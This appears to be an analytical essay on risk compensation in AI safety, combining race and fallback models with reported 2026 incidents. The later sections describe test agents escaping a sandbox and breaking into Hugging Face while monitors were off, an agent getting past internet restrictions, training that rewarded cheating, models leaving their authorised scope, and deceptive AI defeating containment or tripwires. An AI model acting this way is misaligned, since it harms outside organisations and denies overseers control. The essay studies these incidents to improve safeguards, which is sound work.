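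Suppose, using invented figures, that deploying a system brings the developer 10 and everyone else 10, whether or not a catastrophe follows. In a catastrophe, the developer would lose 50 and everyone else would lose 950. The developer deploys the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, since 20% of 50 is 10. Society as a whole benefits on average only if the chance is below 2%, since 2% of 1,000 is 20. Between 2% and 20%, the developer deploys a system that does more harm than good on average. Reducing the chance from 30% to 10% leads to a deployment with an average net loss of 80, while reducing it to 1% leads to one with an average net benefit of 10.

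Guest and colleagues write about alignment, but a fallback moves the edges of the valley as well.

| Fallback | Developer deploys if the risk is below | Society benefits if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% |
| Halves everyone's loss | 40% | 4% |
| Halves only other people's loss | 20% | 3.8% |
| Halves only the developer's loss | 40% | 2.1% |

Halving everyone's loss has a real benefit, since it makes some fairly safe systems worth deploying that weren't before. But the developer will now also release a system with a 30% chance of catastrophe, at an average net cost of 130. Protecting only other people narrows the range of risks at which the developer releases systems that do more harm than good on average, by raising its lower end. That range would disappear if the fallback reduced other people's loss from 950 to 50.

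The valley can be worse with two developers. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyses a game in which each of two players can press a button to start recursive self-improvement, where an AI system develops better versions of itself. The level of risk is r. The results for three values of r follow if pressing the button benefits the player who presses it by 1 and harms both players by r.

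At r = 3/2, pressing hurts the player more than it helps, so nobody presses and both get zero. At r = 3/4, pressing gains a player 1/4 but reduces the other player's payoff by 3/4, so both press and end up with −1/2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 1/4, both press and gain 1/2. Halving the harm from 3/2 to 3/4 therefore makes both players worse off, whether a disaster becomes half as likely or half as severe.

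The same article considers the opposite extreme, where two such processes are no riskier than one. At r = 3/2, neither player wants to press first, but once one has pressed, the other loses nothing by pressing too. A fallback that reassured only the bolder player could then lead both to press.

Guest and colleagues point out that anyone who influences the decision can lead society into the valley, including a regulator or a public that would otherwise have objected. This can also happen when a company decides whether to start or continue training, because a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous before its release.

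People can also enter the valley by mistake. Guest and colleagues worry that alignment work may create a false sense of security, by making a system look safer than it is or by solving problems in today's systems with methods that won't work on later ones. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which behaved in obviously misaligned ways in 2023. They think Microsoft could have made the chatbot behave better with existing methods, but that the company's failure to do so may have been good for the world, because it alerted many people to the problem and did little harm. This is similar to the argument that small floods keep people aware of the flood risk.

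They nevertheless recommend that developers keep the ability to change or withdraw a system after release, for example by letting customers use it over the internet without giving them a copy. That is a sensible fallback, but a developer could feel less need to be sure about a system it can withdraw next week. Withdrawal helps most with failures that people notice in time to stop them.

### Rivals who spend a safety gain on performance

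Competition can cancel the benefit of safety work even when every company would prefer to keep it. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore this problem with a model in which each company can get better performance by accepting more risk. In the model, a safety breakthrough allows a company to be safer at the same performance or perform better at the same risk.

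An invented example shows why rivals may choose higher performance when it becomes less risky. Two identical companies compete for a market worth 1 to the winner. Each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−a × combined performance), where a is the risk that each unit of performance adds. In equilibrium, each company chooses a performance of 1/(2a), which rises as a falls.

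If a is 0.1, each company chooses a performance of 5, and they have a 37% chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose a breakthrough then halves a to 0.05. If both companies stayed at 5, their chance of avoiding disaster would rise to 61%. But each can gain by pulling ahead, so both move to 10. This brings the chance of avoiding disaster back down to 37%, and each company still has an even chance of winning if there is no disaster.

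Companies can't keep offsetting safety gains with higher performance if performance has a limit. Suppose neither company can afford to go above 10. After the first breakthrough they are both at the limit, so if a second one halves a again to 0.025, they stay there and avoid disaster 61% of the time. The first breakthrough doesn't make disaster less likely, but the second makes it much less likely. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, also finds that small safety insights have no effect until the companies reach their limit. It concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies aren't safety-conscious, because such companies are probably at that limit already.

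The group says a safety gain can raise total risk only under quite restrictive assumptions, which it thinks are highly unlikely to hold in practice. It adds that the limit may move, because a safety discovery could help researchers develop more powerful technology. Some compensation would then occur even among companies that had seemed to be at their limit.

To add a fallback to the two-company example, suppose a disaster also costs each company d, on top of losing the market. The companies then choose a combined performance at which the chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−1/(1 + 2d)). If a fallback halves d from 1 to 0.5, the probability of disaster rises from 28% to 39% and the offset rate is 0.39. If it halves d from 100 to 50, the probability rises from 0.50% to 0.99% and the offset rate is about 0.99. A fallback never quite backfires in this example, but competition removes nearly all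 of its benefit when a disaster would cost the companies much more than the market is worth to them.

Halving only the public's loss would again leave the probability of disaster where it was, since d is the companies' own loss.

### Races between states

States may be even more willing than companies to take risks to avoid losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing to deploy a powerful technology such as an AI weapon. Each state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker and safer version, or deploy the most capable version it can. Winning is worth 0, a shared disaster −1, and losing the race −e, where e is "enmity", or how bad each state thinks it would be for the other to win.

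In one of their examples, e is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most capable version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always use it. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can be content to wait. Above 20%, the leader can also be content to wait. The lowest overall risk that the states can reach therefore jumps when a safety improvement moves the chance of disaster from just above one of these thresholds to just below it. Once the technology is safe enough that both states always use it, further improvements reduce the overall risk.

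The draft does not discuss fallbacks, but its payoffs suggest how one would affect the race. If a fallback made a disaster half as bad, the disaster would count as −0.5 and losing would still count as −0.3. Losing would then be 60% as bad as a disaster, up from 30%. This is roughly the same as doubling the enmity between the states, although it also makes an endless stalemate worse relative to a disaster. Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. If a fallback made a disaster less bad than losing, a state might prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but they rule out that case by assumption.

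They also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high and the trailing state still has a reasonable chance of winning, it has a strong reason to cut corners. The leader may respond by taking more risks.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that learning about a rival's capabilities can either lower or raise risk. Two states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but drastically reduce safety to win if they learn that they are close. On balance, making capabilities public reduces risk unless a small lead in performance makes a state very likely to win.

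### A race in which faster safety progress helps

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model that gives more reason for optimism about safety work. Two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely the further above the threshold they are.

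Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current state of the race. When the risk of going too fast is low, the firms race. When it is high, they pace themselves, with the leader stopping to let safety or its rival catch up. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. Safety improvements that lower this risk could therefore encourage racing. But faster progress on the safety threshold makes pacing more likely, because firms that stay level with the threshold can then grow quickly without danger and have less to gain by breaking away.

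This model differs from Trammell's in what safety work does. In Trammell's main example, it makes every risky system somewhat less risky, and the company's reward for using a riskier one grows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the level of capability that is completely safe. Only the second kind of safety work gives developers a profitable alternative to taking risks, and even then firms can remain stuck in a race when safety advances almost as fast as they can advance.

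If a fallback let both firms carry on as usual after half of all disasters, it would affect their decisions in the same way as halving the risk, and firms that had been pacing themselves might start to race. A fallback that saved lives but didn't protect the firms' profits would not have this effect. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to cooperate if they took society's losses into account. Such firms might therefore also become a little less cautious when the public was better protected.

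### Experiments with imaginary AI races

Researchers have recently started to test race models on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster but raised the winner's risk of a setback. Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development, much as Stafford and colleagues predict for a state that is behind but can still win.

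The experiment also varied the winner's maximum risk of a setback, which makes it relevant to how people respond to protection. People tended to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 60% or 90% than when it was 10%. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no difference, so they only weakly support the idea that people are more cautious when they face greater danger themselves.

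*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same kind of game and found that they behaved more extremely than people. It compares the results with a theoretical model in which the most common strategy depends on the maximum risk. At 10%, the most common strategy is to always choose unsafe development. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to start safe and then copy. If that theory is right, protecting the winner from setbacks could make a cautious race reckless. The language models' choices are poor evidence of what a company's managers would do, although they may matter more if companies let AI systems make such decisions.

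Both experiments varied the probability of a setback. Neither tested a fallback, and people may react differently to a smaller loss than to a less likely one. A useful follow-up would keep the probability fixed and separately vary how much the winner loses and how much bystanders lose.

### Caps, licences and prices

The most direct remedy is to stop developers from responding to extra safety by deploying more capable systems. Trammell suggests policies that increase safety work and cap capability at the same time. In the earlier example, where a fallback lowered k from 9 to 7, a cap that held C at 1 would have kept the probability of failure at 10%. The expected loss would then have fallen to 0.67 instead of rising to 1.81. A cap also makes it less important to predict how a company will respond, which is useful because nobody can estimate k or S for a real company.

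Guest and colleagues recommend licences, so that a regulator can block a deployment that is good for the developer but bad for society. They think governments' incentives may be closer to the public's because a government would gain less than the developer from any one system. They also suggest a "windfall clause", under which developers would share profits above a very high level. In the valley example, taking away half of the developer's gain would lower the risk at which it deploys from 20% to 10%.

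Their other proposals reduce the number of developers who could make a reckless choice. Governments could restrict access to very large computing clusters, and companies could guard their models' weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) so that a less careful group can't steal them. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that restricting access to computing could concentrate power in too few hands. Licensing also depends on the regulator's judgement, and a regulator that trusted a fallback too much could approve the systems the developer wanted to release.

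*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) argues that weak safety regulation can do harm. In its model, firms invest in both safety and performance, and a regulator can target the companies that build general AI systems, the specialists who adapt them, or both.

Changing the price of computing power is similarly unreliable. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance. For identical developers, a higher price makes disaster less likely only if the difficulty of ensuring safety rises quickly enough as performance improves. Otherwise it makes disaster more likely, because the developers cut back too much on safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the race very safe, since its rivals fall so far behind that it can concentrate on safety. But subsidizing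 a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often increases the risk. The result also depends on the winner's prize being fixed, since a developer that could always earn more from better performance might not slow down after winning.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more difficulty cooperating when they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Inspectors who could see what companies had developed internally would help firms cooperate. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability but also spends more months at each dangerous level, so slowing down reduces the total risk only if the first effect is larger.

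Trammell also advises people who choose safety projects to prefer work that makes the systems companies were going to deploy anyway much safer, without doing the same for more capable systems that companies are holding back out of fear. They should also prefer measures that developers can't respond to quickly or that work better than developers think. Testing models for dangerous abilities avoids much of the problem, because it can correct a developer's belief that a system is safe without making the system safer to deploy.

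For fallbacks, this favours measures that would limit harm from systems already in use and that clearly would not contain a much more powerful one. Publishing a fallback's limits could discourage a company from relying on it too much. This assumes that the company weighs risks and benefits roughly as these models do. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* similarly models a reasonable developer as trading safety against usefulness, but warns that this fits some situations poorly. The political feasibility of a safety measure may not even depend mainly on how much it reduces usefulness.

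## What AI companies have done when safeguards improved or failed

No study has measured an offset rate for an AI company. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell asked readers for any attempts to estimate the degree of compensation for dangers that threaten humanity's survival. For now, the evidence is what companies have released, what their safety policies allow, and how they reacted when tests went badly wrong in 2026. Much of it comes from the companies themselves, which know the most about these events but have reputations to protect.

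### Training on human feedback

Trammell's example from AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This makes models more reliable, so it is a form of prevention. Trammell suggests that it may also make some companies comfortable releasing models that are more capable and so perhaps more dangerous, but he gives no evidence about any particular release.

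Some people also object that human feedback helped researchers build more powerful systems. Trammell separates this from risk compensation, which concerns what a company is willing to release, not what it can build. A contributor to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that if people had not adopted the method, the most likely reason would be that a cruder alternative worked just as well. In that case, companies would probably have released similar models anyway, and human feedback would have had little effect on what they could build or chose to release.

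Trammell's suggestion is hard to test because people prefer answers that are useful as well as safe. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models and checked how closely safety tests followed that score. Two tests of how well models satisfy human preferences had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with the capability score. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the preference tests were measuring much the same thing. A company that released a model because it did well on the preference tests could have been responding to its usefulness rather than its safety.

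The overlap also lets companies present a more capable model as a safer one, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". A company that believed its own claim might become less careful even though its model was no safer.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) developed ways to detect and adjust concepts such as honesty in a model's internal activity. They hoped this would help with deceptive alignment, where an AI pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. In an appendix, they warned that their work might also make people less concerned about deceptive alignment, which could encourage developers or countries to race harder.

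The answer was given on a standard form that asks researchers to name one way their work could hasten the danger, so it is not a prediction that the harm will outweigh the benefit. The form comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which also describes an opposing effect. Designers are more likely to include safety features when those features become cheaper. A cheap test for dishonesty could therefore lead companies both to test more models and to release riskier ones.

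### Safety policies as conditional permission

Large AI companies have written policies that say which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
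- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI can still release a Critical model if it has stronger safeguards during development and before release, and judges that they sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Its rules are therefore designed to allow more capable models when safeguards improve.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company releases a model only if the chance of severe harm is at most 1%.

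| Model and safeguards | Risk without safeguards | Share of risk removed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, old safeguards | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Model A, new safeguards | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Model B, old safeguards | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Model B, new safeguards | 10% | 90% | 1% |

With the old safeguards, the company can release only Model A. The new ones would cut Model A's risk to 0.2%, but they would also bring Model B within the limit. If the company switches to Model B, the risk returns to 1% and the offset rate is 1.

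The limit keeps the offset rate from going any higher, as long as the company obeys it and measures the risk correctly. If the new safeguards really remove only 70% of Model B's risk, the company will release a model with a 3% chance of severe harm while believing the chance is 1%. A limit on each model's risk also doesn't limit the total risk across models. Ten releases, each with an independent 1% risk, together have a nearly 10% chance of causing severe harm at least once.

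Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, which weakened the link between safeguards and permission to continue development. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic describes the new version as a complete rewrite built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

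Under this policy, a company in a close race might go ahead with or without a new safeguard. The safeguard would then keep most of its benefit, as it would with any developer that shows little restraint.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied its policy to a Critical model in September 2026. On 7 August, it had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a coming model called Astra. It then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and two days later released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

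OpenAI initially limited Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later for defensive work. It also trained the model to refuse more requests and added monitoring that stops actions the user may not have authorised. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

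OpenAI tested how often its models refuse when users try to trick them into giving forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so the share that got through fell by about 79%, from 41% to 8.5%. By the break-even rule, this gain would disappear if each successful request did nearly five times as much harm. That could happen with a model that can attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, although the limits on access should reduce the harm. The test requests are not a random sample of what criminals would try.

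One of two reasonable readings of the release is that OpenAI deliberately traded safety for benefit. Better safeguards let more people, including those who find and fix security flaws, use a better model. The order of events supports this reading because OpenAI strengthened its protections in response to Astra's abilities, whereas in ordinary risk compensation people become better protected first and then take more risk.

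On the second reading, the safeguards caused the extra risk, because OpenAI's policy would have blocked the release without them. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, when it first released a model it treated as "High", the level below Critical. The danger those safeguards had to contain also increased over those seven months.

Both readings describe the same decision. OpenAI intended the exchange, but it set the terms itself, and a hospital that suffers an attack had no say. Critics can fairly call the decision risk compensation if total expected harm went up. The refusal rates are not enough to determine whether it did, because they don't measure how much harm each successful request could do or how many people will try.

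### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do if it attempts something forbidden, so the incident is a useful case for asking whether people who trusted a fallback dropped other precautions.

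According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company tested the models without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so that the results would reflect their full ability. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of actions that come with OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct were also not running during the tests.

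The filters were off to keep the results accurate, since a hacking test reveals little if a filter blocks the hacking. That doesn't explain why monitors were missing, because a monitor can raise an alarm without interfering with the test. OpenAI later ran one of its tests of Astra with the safeguards in observation-only mode.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) comes closest to explaining why there were no monitors. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest because they could combine strong abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. By that standard, monitoring an isolated test would seem less urgent. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models, by OpenAI's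 current estimate. OpenAI therefore probably did less monitoring because the test was sandboxed, although it does not say so directly.

Safeguards protect best when several of them would have to fail together. In an invented example, a sandbox lets through 5% of escape attempts and a separate monitor misses 1% of those, so 0.05% of attempts escape undetected. If engineers improve the sandbox to let through only 1%, but testers then stop using the monitor, 1% of attempts escape undetected, 20 times as many as before. After the incident, OpenAI similarly concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that controls should overlap and work independently.

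OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems in this kind of test. Both findings suggest that the missing precautions mattered. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors it had in June might have done worse.

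The staff's reaction to an early warning is harder to interpret. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. They may have trusted the sandbox to hold, or not understood what they were seeing. In late May, another team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but in early July the incident-response leaders did not grasp the message board's significance. This was at least partly a failure of communication.

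Other causes did not involve anyone becoming less careful. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some used riskier methods the longer they worked. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model for cheating.

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates what advanced AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their aim as gaining an independent understanding of how the models behaved. Outsiders still depend mainly on OpenAI to explain why the monitors were missing.

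OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about, so simple misconfiguration does not explain the case well. Trust in the sandbox's isolation probably led to weaker monitoring. It is less clear that the sandbox made OpenAI careless overall, because sandboxes are meant for testing dangerous abilities in isolation, and some tests would be irresponsible without one.

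Misconfiguration explains incidents at Anthropic better than risk compensation does. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anadolu Agency reported that three of the company's models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A faulty setup can expose outsiders even if nobody has become less careful. Testers might have checked their environment less often because they believed it was sealed, but showing this would require records of what they checked and when.

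### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's reactions became stronger as the harm grew.

| Date in 2026 | What had happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Suspicious activity inside the company's network | Investigated and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | A shared internal service went down | Repaired it and resumed the tests within days |
| 19–25 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face | Stopped the tests, then all use and training of the main model involved |
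| By 18 August | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold |

OpenAI's response fits the idea that people take more precautions after they experience harm. While the problem stayed inside the company, work stopped for a few days at most. After the agents damaged another company and OpenAI had to publicly disclose its part, it accepted large costs and delays to its research. It moved staff to safety and security, and it now requires monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing.

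OpenAI also changed the rule for responding to serious alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This gives responders less room to let the activity continue because they trust the sandbox.

However, other things changed besides felt harm. OpenAI knew much more by late July than its on-call staff had known in June. It also attributes its August slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. The evidence about Astra might have led to some of the same precautions even if no agent had ever escaped.

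Anthropic also cut back, halting external cyber tests and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had dropped its pledge to pause six months earlier, so a company's written policy can be a poor guide to what it will do after an accident.

By September, a much smaller event seems to have been enough to stop work at OpenAI. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run had got past internet restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents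 in which agents had probed US government websites. If the first account is right, the July break-in made OpenAI more willing to stop work over a near miss.

OpenAI then held back a model before it had hurt anyone. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that conditional permission can also restrain a company. In OpenAI's tests before the September release, the earlier Astra had not tried to attack surrounding systems on the hardest hacking tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards had tried in 56% of cases.

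But the extra precautions also allowed OpenAI to resume its largest training run on 28 August, and it released Astra less than a week later. After the September pause, it said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Each accident led to more safeguards, and continuing with them is still slower and safer than continuing without them. But because the safeguards also allowed further progress, researchers who measured only the safeguards would overestimate how much the risk had fallen.

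How long the caution will last is also uncertain. The flood researchers assumed that awareness jumps after a disaster and then fades. OpenAI's commitment to its monitoring rule could fade in the same way, since the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the models it watches. Whether OpenAI still applies the rule in 2028 will be better evidence of a lasting effect than a two-week pause is.

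### What a measurement would need

A real test would compare release decisions before and after a safeguard became available for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the next model is. OpenAI's protections for Astra don't meet this condition, because the company strengthened them in response to that model. A technique that outsiders published unexpectedly would be a better case, if only some companies could use it because of how their systems work. Progress at the other companies would then indicate how fast capability would have grown without the technique. Ignoring that growth would make the offset rate look too high, as it would for a town that would have grown without its levee.

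Before a safeguard is ready, companies could write down what they would release without it and when. An outside body could keep the plan and compare it with what happened. Managers might exaggerate their caution if they knew somebody would publish the result, so the plan should be one they already use to assign staff and computing power.

Researchers would also need to measure expected harm, which is difficult for disasters that have not happened. They could count near misses, such as attempts by an agent to act outside its task, but a company that monitors more will also find more of these, so the count can rise while the models improve. In its investigation, OpenAI ran its latest monitors over stored records of earlier training. Researchers could use a similar method to make the counts comparable, by running the same monitor over records from before and after a new safeguard.

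Researchers also have to measure safety separately from general capability, or a more capable model will look like a safer one. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety test report how closely its scores correlate with capability. To assess a fallback, researchers would need separate figures for how often failures happen and how much damage each one does.

Accident investigations could provide some of the necessary information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether training had encouraged the misconduct. It would also help to record why any safeguard was missing and whether the people who left it out were relying on another. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months,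 though narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

Companies may respond to a safeguard only after a delay, so even researchers with good records would have to wait for a full answer. But a company upgrading its sandboxes could answer part of the question within months by checking whether better sandboxes lead teams to relax other precautions. It could give the new version to its testing teams in random order, and record for each team how many tests were monitored and how quickly the team responded to alerts. If teams with the new sandboxes monitored less, the company could immediately require every team to keep its monitors on.

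## What carries over to a catastrophe that can happen only once

A company can find out whether better sandboxes make its teams careless because it runs many tests and survives the bad ones. Drivers, banks and riverside towns can also learn from losses, their own or other people's. Nobody could learn from an AI failure that killed everyone or left humanity permanently out of power, because it could happen only once.

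### Responding to protection that nobody has tried

The basic incentive carries over because a smaller loss is worth less effort to avoid, whether it can happen once or many times. People also respond to mere promises of protection, as investors in the German savings banks did.

People can't learn from experience that they are wrong about a catastrophe that can happen only once. A driver who relies too much on new brakes can learn from a few near misses, and a bank can learn from watching another bank fail. Players in the 2023 geoengineering game knew the true odds that their fallback would work, but nobody can tell an AI developer the odds for its own fallback. A developer that is wrong about its fallback could therefore stay wrong until the catastrophe happened.

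Some catastrophes would give more warning than others. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh distinguishes decisive risks, which strike all at once like a nuclear war, from accumulative risks, which build up slowly like a financial crisis (discussed in Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *Responses to Critics*, 2025). People could learn from an accumulative risk as it built up, though perhaps no single step would look dangerous enough to make them stop.

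AI companies also learned from the accidents that led them to pause work in 2026, but mainly about how well test environments contain today's models. The accidents are weak evidence about whether a plan to shut down data centres would contain a system that had prepared for it. A drill could show that staff can cut the power, but not that they could do so while an AI was trying to stop them.

### When people overrate a fallback

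As in the earlier example, a developer bears the whole loss from a failure and gives up its least effective precautions first. The probability of failure is p = 1/(1+e), where e is the developer's effort. Without a fallback, a failure causes a loss of 100. The developer chooses its effort according to how much it thinks the fallback reduces that loss.

| What the fallback does to severity | What the developer believes it does | Probability of failure | Expected loss |
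|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | – | 10% | 10 |
| Cuts it by a tenth | Cuts it by a tenth | 10.5% | 9.5 |
| Cuts it by a tenth | Halves it | 14.1% | 12.7 |
| Halves it | Halves it | 14.1% | 7.1 |
| Halves it | Nothing | 10% | 5 |

In the third row, the developer acts as if severity had halved when it has fallen by only a tenth. The expected loss would have fallen to 9 if the developer hadn't changed its behaviour, but it rises to 12.7, an offset rate of 3.7. By the break-even rule, a fallback this weak increases the expected loss once failures become more than about 11% more likely, and this developer lets them become 41% more likely.

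The damage is greater if prevention works like the row of identical filters, because the developer then lets failures become twice as likely and the expected loss rises from 10 to 18.

A run of successes wouldn't reveal the mistake. If each new system had a 10% chance of failing, there would be a 59% chance that five in a row would all go well. If each had a 14.1% chance of failing, there would still be a 47% chance. The developer might take the successes as a sign that its fallback was good, although the fallback had never done anything.

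People can also underrate a fallback. In the last row, the developer thinks the fallback is useless and stays as careful as before, so the expected loss falls by the full half. But overrating and underrating may not balance out when several developers judge the same fallback, because the one with the highest opinion of it is likely to rely on it first, as in Trout's winner's curse.

### Fallbacks that fail together with prevention

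A fallback matters only after prevention has failed, and whatever caused that failure may also make the fallback fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem for AI safety methods. Many developers now rely on "defence in depth", using several protections so that people stay safe if some fail.

Suppose there are ten protections, each with a 10% chance of failing, and harm occurs only if all of them fail. If they fail independently, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they all fail in exactly the same conditions, it is 10%, the same as with only one protection.

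Dung and Mai compared seven ways of training or designing safe AI with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals or a sudden jump in capability. The three methods that fit most easily into current practice were training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. These three had almost all their weaknesses in common. Six of the seven methods could fail if a system learned to behave well in training but behaved dangerously in new situations.

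These are judgements from theory and published research, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They left out measures that limit the harm from a poorly aligned system, but extending their reasoning to fallbacks seems reasonable. If developers train a backup goal in the same way as the main goal, both may go wrong in the same unfamiliar situation. An AI that can hide its intentions from its developers may also recognise a tripwire. But a stockpile of food and medicine doesn't depend on anyone understanding the AI.

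Shared weaknesses can make a fallback look much better in tests than it would be in a real failure. Suppose a containment system stops 90% of the failures that engineers stage. Of the real failures that get past prevention, 40% are ordinary accidents, which the system also stops 90% of the time. The other 60% involve an AI that has been deceiving its developers, and the system stops only 20% of those. Overall, it stops 48% of the real failures that reach it.

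If the failures that a measure stops do no harm, a developer that trusted the measure's test result would think it could accept ten times as many failures without increasing the expected loss. The expected loss would actually start to rise before the number of failures doubled.

Risk compensation can also cause safeguards to fail together. A sudden jump in capability could defeat most of the methods that Dung and Mai reviewed. If a developer deploys a much more capable system because it trusts its fallback, it may therefore weaken its prevention as well.

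Dung and Mai recommend prioritising methods that fail in different conditions from the leading ones, often even if those methods are less reliable on their own. For fallbacks, this favours simple measures such as spare food and hand-operated power switches over a second AI training method.

### Fallbacks that don't help the developer

As in the earlier models, the response to a fallback also depends on whose loss it reduces. A developer who expects to die if an AI escapes control has a selfish reason to take more risk if a shelter would keep them alive. They have no such reason if the fallback is a dummy goal that would stop the AI from creating vast numbers of suffering minds, because they would still die. A self-interested developer should therefore compensate less for fallbacks against s-risks than for fallbacks that might save their own life.

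This assumes that the developer wouldn't be among the victims of the s-risk. In the same reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues consider a future in which AI systems leave humans alive but permanently miserable. They argue that competition for resources would poorly explain this outcome, because an AI that took enough to reduce people to bare subsistence would have the same reason to take the rest, and those people would die. If they are right, developers have little reason to fear lasting misery for themselves. But that doesn't make s-risks unlikely in general, because artificial minds could suffer after every human was dead.

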